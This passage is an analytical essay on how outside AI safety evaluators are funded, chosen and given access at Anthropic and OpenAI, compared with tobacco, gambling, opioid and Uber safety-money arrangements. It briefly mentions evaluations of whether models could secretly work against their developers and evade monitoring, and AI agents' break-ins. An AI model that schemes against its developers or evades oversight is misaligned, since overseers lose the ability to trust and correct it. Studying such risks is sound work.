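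AI companies have worked with outside testers for several years. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of early versions of its models from GPT-4 onwards. In September 2026, after break-ins by AI agents that summer, Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to the company. Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI.

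Anthropic set out its terms on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six evaluators' work.

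METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle level at which evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval.

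Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its appointment, because Anthropic chose METR, while banks don't choose their examiners. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains rules for selecting outside reviewers and redacting reports, but the company wrote those rules and has revised the policy several times.

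The right to publish was also less secure than the final terms suggest. In September, Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by October 8. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

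The companies' concern about trade secrets is reasonable, but information can be commercially valuable and also important for judging a risk. One proposal in the talks would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would have reduced leaks but made each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

### OpenAI's assessors

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

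- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings.

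Goodfire's work includes helping OpenAI debug its training runs, which OpenAI has an obvious interest in doing well. The other assignments could produce findings that the company would rather keep private.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

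Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees tell it. OpenAI must formally confirm the information, or Apollo must establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can still contact the assessors, but Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

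Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said that talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

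Mowshowitz thinks the four organizations are good choices and the investigations are valuable, but concludes that the programme provides less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

### Auditors under the Accord and Illinois law

OpenAI also presents its assessments as a way to meet the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed on September 29 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The signatories promised to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the controls, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and give an independent board committee oversight of the whole system. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord is one page long and that President Trump called the approach "self-policing".

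In December the companies agreed to each hire an auditor by December 31 and put minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for completing an audit. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits that examined quite different things.

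Illinois's new law is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers there will not be able to stop being audited after a bad report. But Gujarat's audits were also compulsory and annual, and auditors still lied for the plants that hired them. If Illinois developers choose and pay their own auditors, the state will need some way to check the auditors' work.

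| Arrangement | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who can edit the report | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant could shop for a lenient auditor | The plant, by hiring someone else |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central pool | No plant had influence through fees | The plant could not dismiss its auditor |
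| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR's donors; Anthropic provides offices and equipment | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Presumably either side |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI, with their agreement | METR's donors pay for METR; less clear for the others | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Apollo's pilot lasts four months; a renewal would need OpenAI's consent |
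| Auditors under the Accord | Each company | Presumably each company | Presumably a matter for each contract | The company, since the pledge is voluntary |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Depends on how the state applies the law | The developer may change auditors but must have an audit |

The AI arrangements give evaluators more control over their reports than over whether they are hired again. An evaluator with a right to publish can release an unfavourable finding, but the company can still choose a different evaluator the next year.

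Gujarat's system would be difficult to copy because few organizations can evaluate frontier models, and each needs time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in such complex fields an outside body could assign auditors for longer than a year. They also think reputation may work better where there are few auditors, but add that American experience shows it isn't enough without regulation. Rechecks would be harder too, because AI evaluators may disagree about what counts as an acceptable risk, whereas chemists rechecking a chimney can measure it against the same limit.

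### Payment in money and in access

METR tries to avoid financial dependence by refusing money from the companies whose models it evaluates and from their employees, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. It relies on donations, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is less than 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, so a small fixed charge on the largest AI companies could pay for several organizations of METR's size.

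METR does accept access to models and free use of them for tests, and has long done so. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had provided non-public access and computing credits. Free use saves METR money, but the access probably matters more. A company that dislikes a report can't cut METR's salaries, but it can deny METR access to its next model, which no donor can provide.

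Working with several companies gives METR some protection. If Anthropic cut off its access, METR could keep working with OpenAI and tell the public what had happened. That would hurt Anthropic's reputation, particularly after it had advertised METR's independence. A small evaluator with one client would have much less protection.

The funding of the other evaluators is less settled. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that nobody had decided how the industry should pay for them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially. An evaluation firm that earns most of its income from a few AI companies would struggle to meet the second condition.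 Apollo's terms with OpenAI restrict what OpenAI can remove from a report, but Apollo still has a commercial interest in being invited back.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who know where to look, and the company can dismiss them. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

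In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

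Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Wang wrote that the dismissals signaled to the remaining staff that they could be fired too if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

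OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They gave no details, saying the company usually keeps employment matters private.

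The two accounts disagree less about whether the researchers shared information than about whether they broke a clear rule and whether that was really why they were fired. Outsiders can't settle either point without seeing the material and the policy. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. Their view is a judgment about the company's credibility and doesn't show what happened in October.

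Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, which is evidence against that prediction. The programme as a whole, however, was narrower than Altman had promised.

The effect on other employees is the same whichever account is true. In a post that CNBC quoted, Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. A list of approved contacts could help by making clear who may talk to an evaluator. But it also lets OpenAI know who is talking, so an employee with bad news may prefer to stay off it. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would address this fear more directly.

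### Donors who own AI shares

Evaluators funded by donations aren't paid directly by the companies they check, but much of the money available for AI safety may soon come from people who grew rich on AI shares. If Anthropic's employees gave away 1 percent of their estimated $232 billion in equity, that would be about $2.3 billion, more than 30 times what METR raised in six months. METR will therefore forgo more money by refusing employees' donations, and other safety nonprofits may decide not to do the same.

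A nonprofit whose donors own Anthropic shares might hesitate to criticise Anthropic. A damaging report could lower the value of the shares and offend donors who are proud of the company or have friends there. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape. METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some of its funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that promotes evidence-based giving and has long supported AI safety research.

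The reply is that donors are separate from the company. Anthropic's managers can't cancel a grant from a shareholder's foundation, and the donor may want the recipient to criticise AI companies freely, since people often give to AI safety because they think AI is dangerous. A donor can also sell the shares before making grants, so that a later fall in Anthropic's share price doesn't reduce the money available to the nonprofit.

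A nonprofit funded by a shareholder may have more to lose from offending that donor than from a fall in the share price. Suppose a foundation owns $1 billion of Anthropic shares and gives away 5 percent of their value each year, including $2 million to one nonprofit. If that nonprofit publishes a report that lowers the share price by 10 percent, and the foundation cuts all its grants in proportion, the nonprofit loses $200,000 a year. If the report offends the foundation and the foundation withdraws its support, the nonprofit loses the whole $2 million.

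A nonprofit can limit this danger by having donors with different interests. METR's funders include the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, so losing one would not necessarily close it. Its staff have also publicly questioned Anthropic's direction, as Chris Painter did when the company weakened its promise to pause. That is some evidence of independence, but METR may not be typical, because it has unusually strict rules about money. A better test would compare how nonprofits with Anthropic shareholders as donors and nonprofits without them write about the same Anthropic decision.

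## Levies and profits set aside to repair harm

METR avoids depending on the companies it evaluates by funding itself with donations. Governments and courts can also separate safety money from the seller by making the seller hand over part of its revenue for someone else to spend. The seller's managers then no longer control the budget, but whoever receives the money may come to want the sales to continue. How serious that problem becomes depends on whether the payments rise with sales, who decides how to spend them, and whether the recipient has any power over the seller's market.

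### A settlement tied to cigarette sales

In November 1998 the largest American tobacco companies settled lawsuits by 46 states over the cost of treating sick smokers. The other four states, including Florida, had already settled separately. The companies accepted limits on their advertising and agreed to pay the states every year. According to *The Master Settlement Agreement*, a summary by the National Association of Attorneys General, these payments continue as long as companies that joined the settlement sell cigarettes in the United States.

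Leaving out some smaller adjustments, each year's payment is

base amount × inflation × [1 − 0.98 × (1 − V/V₀)]

where V is the number of cigarettes the companies ship that year and V₀ is the number they shipped in 1997. If shipments fall by half, the payment falls by 49 percent before inflation. The inflation term grows by at least 3 percent a year, so the payment holds steady when sales shrink slowly and falls when they shrink fast.

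Florida's settlement has the same kind of volume rule. The Florida Office of Economic and Demographic Research's *Tobacco Settlement Payments to Florida* puts the 2025 volume at 23.6 percent of the original level, which leaves 25.2 percent of the payment before inflation. It forecasts a volume of 17.8 percent for 2034. Lately, the inflation adjustment has not made up for the fall in sales. Virginia once received $122.5 million, according to the Gazette Leader's *Va. picks up another $122.5 million from cigarette industry*, but its latest payment was just under $110 million.

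### What the states did with the money

The settlement contained no earmark, so each legislature could spend its share on anything. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children* estimates that the states will collect $21.7 billion from tobacco in fiscal year 2026, about $7 billion of it from settlements and the rest from tobacco taxes. They will spend $728.6 million on preventing smoking and helping people quit. That equals 3.4 percent of their tobacco revenue, or about 10 percent of the settlement money, and is 22 percent of what the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends. Maine is the only state that meets the recommendation. Tobacco companies spend almost 12 times as much on marketing as the states spend on prevention.

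Much of the tobacco settlement money pays for things that have little to do with smoking. Nevada's payment supports a health fund and a scholarship programme, according to the Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces $33.7 Million Payment from Ongoing Settlement* (2026). Kentucky received $94.4 million and directed none of it specifically to preventing tobacco use or helping people quit, according to LexingtonKY.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*.

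The yearly figures in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending* suggest that prevention spending depended more on legislatures' decisions than on its link to tobacco revenue. Spending reached $749.7 million in 2002, dropped to about $540 million within three years and recovered to $717.2 million in 2008. It then fell by 36 percent in four years, much faster than cigarette sales. States were short of money in those years, and prevention was easy to cut because no law protected it. Spending in 2026 is close to the 2002 figure, but prices have risen by roughly 80 percent since then.

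Some states also borrowed against the settlement by selling investors bonds backed by future tobacco payments. In 2014, the news organization ProPublica found that state and local governments had promised to repay $64 billion on one type of these bonds, for which they had received only $3 billion. Those bonds paid no interest until they matured decades later, so the debt compounded.

Borrowing changes who depends on cigarette sales. If a state has sold its payments outright, investors bear the loss when people stop smoking, and the state can fight smoking without hurting its own budget. If the state has promised to make up a shortfall, or hopes to get the payments back once it has repaid the bonds, it still benefits from continued sales. In either case, the state has already spent money meant to cover harm in later years.

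### Whether states came to protect the industry

A 2003 court case provides the clearest evidence that states had gained a financial interest in protecting tobacco companies. In a suit brought by smokers, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading them about "light" cigarettes, and to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. The company warned that the bond might bankrupt it and prevent its next settlement payment to the states. More than 30 state attorneys general, who had sued the company a few years earlier, then asked the court to lower the bond, and the judge did.

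The settlement also gives states a reason to police the companies that never joined it. The settling companies can pay a state less if they lose customers to these outsiders, unless the state has diligently enforced a law requiring the outsiders to set money aside for future claims. NAAG's *Enforcing State Tobacco Laws* explains that a state can ban the cigarettes of a manufacturer that misses its deposits, and then seize them. The Virginia Attorney General's *Virginia Receives Nearly $110 Million for Its Diligent Enforcement* attributes the state's latest payment to this enforcement. It shields the big companies from cheaper rivals, but it also keeps very cheap cigarettes off the market, which probably reduces smoking.

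States have nevertheless done a good deal to reduce cigarette sales, mainly by raising taxes. NAAG reports that American cigarette consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019. Regular smoking among high school students fell from 36.4 percent in 1997 to 6.0 percent in 2019. Federal taxes, smoke-free laws and, later, e-cigarettes also contributed to these declines. But if the states had depended very heavily on tobacco money, the declines would probably have been much slower.

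The payment formula helps explain why it wasn't. The settlement gives each state a fixed share of a national payment, so a state that cuts its own smoking loses very little. If a state with 2 percent of the country's smokers and 2 percent of the payments cut its smoking by a tenth, national sales would fall by 0.2 percent and its yearly payment by only about $260,000. States gain financially from protecting the industry only when they do it together, as in the Illinois case.

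Cigarette taxes create a larger dependence. The same state would lose about $29 million in tax revenue, more than a hundred times as much. It can avoid the loss by raising the tax rate, since most smokers keep buying when the price goes up. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids estimates that an extra $1.50 a pack in every state would bring in over $6 billion in the first year and prompt 860,300 adults to quit. For now, a legislature can both reduce smoking and raise more money, but that will get harder as the number of smokers shrinks.

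### A foundation with one tobacco donor

Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, chose who would receive its money. In 2017 it promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new charity, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation's first president was Derek Yach, who had helped create the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. The foundation was to fund research on how to end smoking, including work on products that deliver nicotine without burning tobacco. Philip Morris International sells such products, so it would benefit if smokers switched to them.

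The foundation responded that its legal documents gave the company no control over its research. It had its own board, and its researchers could publish whatever they found. Yach and others also argued that a billion people still smoked, that governments spent little on helping them quit, and that refusing industry money would leave the work undone.

The World Health Organization refused to work with the foundation and urged governments to do the same. Critics pointed out that a charity with a single donor can tell what the donor wants without being told. In *The Lancet* in 2019, Legg and colleagues used the foundation's tax return to show that it spent more on public relations in 2018 ($7.6 million) than on research grants ($6.5 million). These figures supported the suspicion that the company was paying for a better reputation, but one year's accounts don't prove it, since a new organization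 has to make itself known.

Philip Morris International also kept its hold over the foundation's budget despite their legal separation. In 2020 they agreed to yearly payments much smaller than those originally pledged. In 2023 they ended the agreement, and the company made a final payment of $122.5 million. The foundation said it would take no more money from the tobacco industry, and in 2024 it renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking.

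A final payment of this kind is better than a yearly grant because the recipient can spend it without worrying about the next one. It can't undo the company's earlier influence, since the company had already paid for the staff, the research programme and the choice of questions. Many researchers who refused to work with the old foundation may avoid the new one for the same reason.

### Britain's gambling levy

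British gambling companies' licences used to require a yearly contribution to research, prevention or treatment of gambling harm. The licences set no minimum, so companies decided how much to give, much as AI companies decide how much compute to devote to safety. Some gave token amounts. In 2019, five of the largest promised to raise their contributions to 1 percent of what they kept after paying out winnings. Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that paid for treatment and research.

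Some recipients were unwilling to take voluntary contributions from the gambling industry. In 2022 the National Health Service in England stopped accepting GambleAware's money for its gambling clinics, partly because patients and doctors were uncomfortable with the industry's role. No one has shown that the companies told the clinics how to treat people, but the clinics still lost a source of income because its origin made them look compromised.

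A compulsory levy replaced these contributions on April 6, 2025. The government charges it on gross gambling yield, the money a company keeps after paying out winnings. Most online companies pay 1.1 percent, while casinos and betting shops pay 0.5 percent. Businesses the government considers less risky pay as little as 0.1 percent.

The law divides the money by purpose:

- Half goes to treatment, which the National Health Service commissions in England and the Scottish and Welsh governments arrange in their own countries.
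- Three tenths go to prevention, under the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities in England.
- One fifth goes to research, most of it through UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public funder of science.

If an online gambler loses £1,000, the company pays a levy of £11, of which £5.50 goes to treatment, £3.30 to prevention and £2.20 to research. The levy raised nearly £120 million in its first year, about a fifth more than the government had expected. The National Health Service, which had refused donations from the industry, now commissions treatment with money from the levy, and the companies no longer choose how much they give or who receives it.

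The change was hard on organizations that had depended on the old system. GambleAware decided to close by the end of March 2026, and charities that had relied on its grants had to apply to new public bodies still setting up their programmes. It's too early to tell whether the levy has reduced addiction, which changes slowly and depends on many other things.

The levy rises with gambling losses, but the people who spend it don't license gambling companies or decide what games they may offer. The British treasury has more reason to care about sales. Since April 2026 it has taken 40 percent of what companies keep from online casino games, while the levy takes 1.1 percent. As with cigarettes, most of the government's dependence on sales comes from the general tax, and very little comes from the money set aside to repair harm.

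### How Purdue became Knoa

Purdue Pharma made and deceptively marketed OxyContin, an opioid painkiller that helped start an epidemic of addiction in the United States. The company went bankrupt in 2019 under thousands of lawsuits. The courts and creditors gave the business to a new company, Knoa Pharma, rather than shutting it down or selling it. Knoa took over on May 1, 2026, and still sells OxyContin.

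Knoa's income from painkillers is supposed to help repair the harm that painkillers did, but most of the repair money comes from the Sackler family, Purdue's former owners. The settlement is worth $7.4 billion, and *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, by Purdue's law firm Davis Polk, puts the family's contribution at up to $6.5 billion to $7 billion. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday* (2026) says the family paid more than $1.5 billion on May 1 and owes about $500 million in each of the next two years and $400 million in 2029, with smaller payments later. Purdue paid about $900 million.

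The Sacklers owe these sums whatever happens to opioid sales, so treatment programmes don't lose funding when opioid use declines. Basing the debt on past profits avoids the main weakness of the tobacco settlement, but it doesn't fully punish the sellers. A consultant quoted by PharmaVoice notes that the family took about $10.7 billion out of Purdue and will pay back about $7 billion.

Knoa's profits still link repair funding to revenue. Under a bankruptcy plan filed by Purdue Pharma (2025), which a judge confirmed in November 2025, a nonprofit called the Knoa Foundation owns the whole company. Knoa's directors decide how much cash to keep for running costs, research and public health work, and the rest is surplus. Each year the foundation gets 5 percent of the surplus or $5 million, whichever is less. A trust for state and local governments gets 96.7 percent of the remainder, and a trust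 for Native American tribes gets 3.3 percent. Both trusts must use the money to fight the opioid crisis.

| Knoa's surplus for the year | Foundation | State and local governments | Tribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $3 million | $55.1 million | $1.9 million |
| $100 million | $5 million | $91.9 million | $3.1 million |
| $200 million | $5 million | $188.6 million | $6.4 million |

The amounts in the first column are invented, but they show an unusual feature of the design. Once the surplus passes $100 million, the foundation that controls Knoa gains nothing more from higher sales. The governments, which don't run the company, gain the most from higher sales.

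Under the plan, the company's managers need not maximise sales or profits, and must balance money for the opioid crisis against the interests of people affected by its conduct. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures Approval of Purdue Bankruptcy Plan* (2025) reports that a court order bars the company from marketing opioids, lobbying, or basing employees' pay on opioid sales. Any buyer of Knoa's opioid business would have to obey the same order.

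An independent monitor, the former Montana governor Steve Bullock, checks whether Knoa obeys. He can inspect the company's records, must publish a report every quarter, and can ask the bankruptcy court to step in. Knoa pays him, as plants in Gujarat paid their auditors under the old system. But the plan kept Purdue's existing monitor in place unless the governments chose another one, so Knoa couldn't pick a lenient one itself.

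### The states' objection to owning OxyContin

An earlier version of this design would have made governments the owners. In 2020 the Justice Department wanted Purdue to become a "public benefit company" that would work for the communities suing it. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the department was ready to reduce its $2 billion claim by up to $1.775 billion, depending on the new company's expected value. In effect, the federal government would have accepted future profits from OxyContin as part of the payment for past crimes involving the drug.

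In a letter to the department that October, 25 State attorneys general (2020) objected. They argued that the government's job was to enforce the law against opioid companies, and that the public should not have to wonder about "conflicts of interest, or mixed motives". They wanted a sale to a private buyer, as had happened with Insys, another bankrupt opioid maker. A sale might also have brought in more money up front. Members of Congress similarly said, in a letter released by the Office of Representative Katherine Clark (2020), that states would have to weigh law enforcement against their interests as owners.

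The objection didn't prevail at first. Under the plan that Purdue Pharma (2021) announced the next year, a trust for state and local governments would have owned most of the new company, and a trust for tribes would have owned the rest. The Supreme Court rejected that plan in 2024 for a different reason, because the plan protected the Sacklers from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to it. The new negotiations moved ownership to the foundation. *Purdue Pharma Revises Bankruptcy Plan Following Supreme Court Ruling* quotes the revised plan, which describes the successor as a private company subject to the same laws as any other American drug maker.

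This answers the ownership part of the objection, since no state has to direct the sale of OxyContin or defend it as public property. It answers the dependence part less well, because governments still receive nearly all the surplus. The states that settled also chose the first directors and trustees, though the plan required all of them to be independent.

The remaining conflict is probably small. A surplus of $100 million would give the governments about $92 million, or less than $2 million on average for each of the 55 states and territories that signed the settlement. New York alone has secured more than $3 billion from opioid companies. A state attorney general who let Knoa break the law to protect such a small sum would be taking a foolish risk. The tobacco payments, at $7 billion a year, put much more pressure on the states.

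A private sale would have removed even this conflict, but an ordinary owner would have wanted to sell as many pills as the law allowed and would have had no obligation to provide addiction treatment at cost. Under the final design, the public has some financial stake in OxyContin profits, but the owner has little reason to increase them.

### Knoa's first seven months

Knoa Pharma (2026) promises to supply medicines for overdoses and addiction at or below the cost of making them, continuing a programme that began under Purdue. *Just Say Knoa*, from the Boston Institute for Nonprofit Journalism, reports that Purdue made 2 million tablets of an addiction medicine available in 2024 at a penny each, and committed to 3 million the following year. At two tablets a day, 3 million would treat about 4,100 people for a year. That is worth having, but it's a tiny share of the millions of Americans addicted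 to opioids.

Nobody can yet judge how much surplus Knoa will produce. Under the plan, the surplus is measured at the end of each calendar year, so the first distribution can't come before the end of 2026. Knoa started with $135 million in cash, part of it reserved for a cancer drug trial.

Knoa has already acted to protect its opioid income. On July 23 it sued two companies that want to sell a generic version of Hysingla ER, another of its opioid painkillers, as Legal Newsline's *Patent suit filed over proposed generic Hysingla ER tablets* reports. It asked the court to keep the generic off the market until four patents expire. Any drug company would have done this, and Knoa's directors may think they owe it to the communities that receive the surplus. A monopoly may also mean higher prices and fewer pills sold than under competition. But the suit shows that a company with no duty to maximise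 profits can still pursue them, and that a ban on promotion rules out only one way of doing so.

Knoa has also looked for income from other products. In September Knoa Pharma (2026) invited partners to help develop two experimental drugs that it said could bring in substantial revenue, one for brain cancer and one for conditions that include alcohol addiction. If either succeeds, the company could rely less on painkillers to pay for addiction treatment.

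Critics quoted by BINJ doubt that the company that started the problem can help solve it under a new name. Knoa's first chief executive, Marc Kesselman, had been Purdue's chief legal officer. He served only until July, when Michael Goettler, a former head of the drug company Viatris, replaced him. None of the directors or trustees appointed at the launch had worked with Purdue before.

### A foundation that gains from growth

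The OpenAI Foundation also controls a company whose product it considers dangerous, but it has a very different interest in sales. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the nonprofit that had founded it became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The foundation's percentage falls when the company sells new shares, but its stake gains value as the share price rises. It will receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

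The foundation promised $25 billion for two causes, health and "AI resilience", which covers protection against the risks of AI. The announcement set no deadline and didn't divide the sum between the two. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on these causes, jobs and community programmes. $1 billion would be less than 1 percent of what its stake was worth at the reorganization, and only part of the spending would go to safety. Most large American charitable foundations must pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year.

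The income of OpenAI's foundation has no ceiling. If OpenAI's value rises 10 percent from its 2025 level, the foundation gains $13 billion, more than half of its pledge. Knoa's foundation can receive at most $5 million a year, however many pills the company sells. The court order also bars Knoa from promoting its most dangerous product, while OpenAI remains free to advertise, expand and build more capable models.

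The OpenAI Foundation has more power to act against that temptation than any other recipient discussed here. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the directors must consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions. The foundation could slow OpenAI down, but doing so would reduce the value of almost everything it owns, and with it the money for its health research.

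The foundation could weaken this conflict by selling shares and investing the money elsewhere. Its funding for safety research would then no longer depend on OpenAI's growth, but it would give up future gains and perhaps some influence. A payout limit like Knoa's could also weaken the conflict by sending the excess to an outside body with no say in the company.

### Uber's fee and a tax on AI chips

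A company may charge a safety fee without spending the money on safety. In 2014 Uber added a $1 "Safe Rides Fee" to many American trips and told customers that it supported background checks, driver education and other safety work. The journalist Mike Isaac reported in *Super Pumped*, his 2019 history of the company, that the fee brought in nearly $500 million and that Uber never earmarked the money for safety. Employees told Isaac that the fee's main purpose was to increase the profit on each trip. Uber later agreed to pay $28.5 million to settle lawsuits over its safety claims, and renamed the charge a booking fee.

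Uber spent money on safety, and a company can reasonably recover such costs from customers. But the fees went into the general budget, so passengers couldn't tell whether an extra dollar of fees led to an extra dollar of safety work. An AI company that added a safety charge to its subscriptions would raise the same doubt unless an outside body received the money or checked the accounts.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones mentions a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, as a way to pay for safety research. His case for large spending starts from American policy, which values preventing one death at about $10 million. By that measure, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. How much to spend then depends on how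 large the danger is and how far research can reduce it, and nobody knows either very well.

Even a low levy would raise a large sum by the standards of the field. A 1 percent levy on Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 would have raised about $90 million, more than the $71 million that METR secured from donors over six months. A 4.4 percent levy would have matched the earlier estimate of Anthropic's spending on its own safety compute. Applying Britain's 1.1 percent gambling levy to Anthropic's revenue would have raised about $180 million.

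A chip tax would make capability research slightly more expensive, though a rate of a few percent would hardly slow a company that expects its next model to multiply its revenue. The tax would also apply to chips the companies buy for safety research, unless the law exempted them. If governments or companies agreed to pause development, chip purchases would fall, shrinking the safety research budget funded by the tax just when researchers had time to catch up. A reserve built up while chip sales were high would prevent this shortfall.

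The tobacco case suggests that the rules for spending an AI levy would matter more than its rate. If the money went into the general budget, a legislature could spend it on roads and schools and then worry about losing it. An earmark like Britain's, with the money going to research bodies that have no say over chip sales or data centres, would avoid most of this problem. It would also need people outside the companies who can judge AI safety research, much as Gujarat's audit pool needed engineers whom the factories hadn't hired.

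| Arrangement | Does the money rise with sales? | Who spends it? | Can the recipient influence sales? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American tobacco settlement | Yes, almost in proportion to cigarettes sold, plus inflation | State legislatures, on anything | Yes, through taxes and laws, but one state's efforts barely change its payment |
| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, until 2023 | Not by formula; the donor set the amount | The foundation | Only indirectly, through research and publicity |
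| British gambling contributions before 2025 | Loosely; each company chose the amount | Mostly GambleAware | Very little |
| British gambling levy | Yes, at 0.1 to 1.1 percent of what companies keep | Public health and research bodies | Very little, though the government that set the levy also regulates gambling |
| Sackler payments | No | Trusts for governments, tribes, victims and other creditors | No need to, since the debt is fixed |
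| Knoa's surplus | Yes, but the foundation's part stops at $5 million a year | Mostly state and local governments, on the opioid crisis | Governments through law enforcement; the foundation through its control of Knoa |
| OpenAI Foundation | Yes, through the value of its shares, with no ceiling | The foundation | Yes, it appoints the company's directors |
| Uber's Safe Rides Fee | Yes, $1 a trip | Uber, on anything | Yes, Uber is the seller |
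| Proposed tax on AI chips | Yes, with chip purchases | Depends on the law | Depends on whether the spending body also regulates AI |
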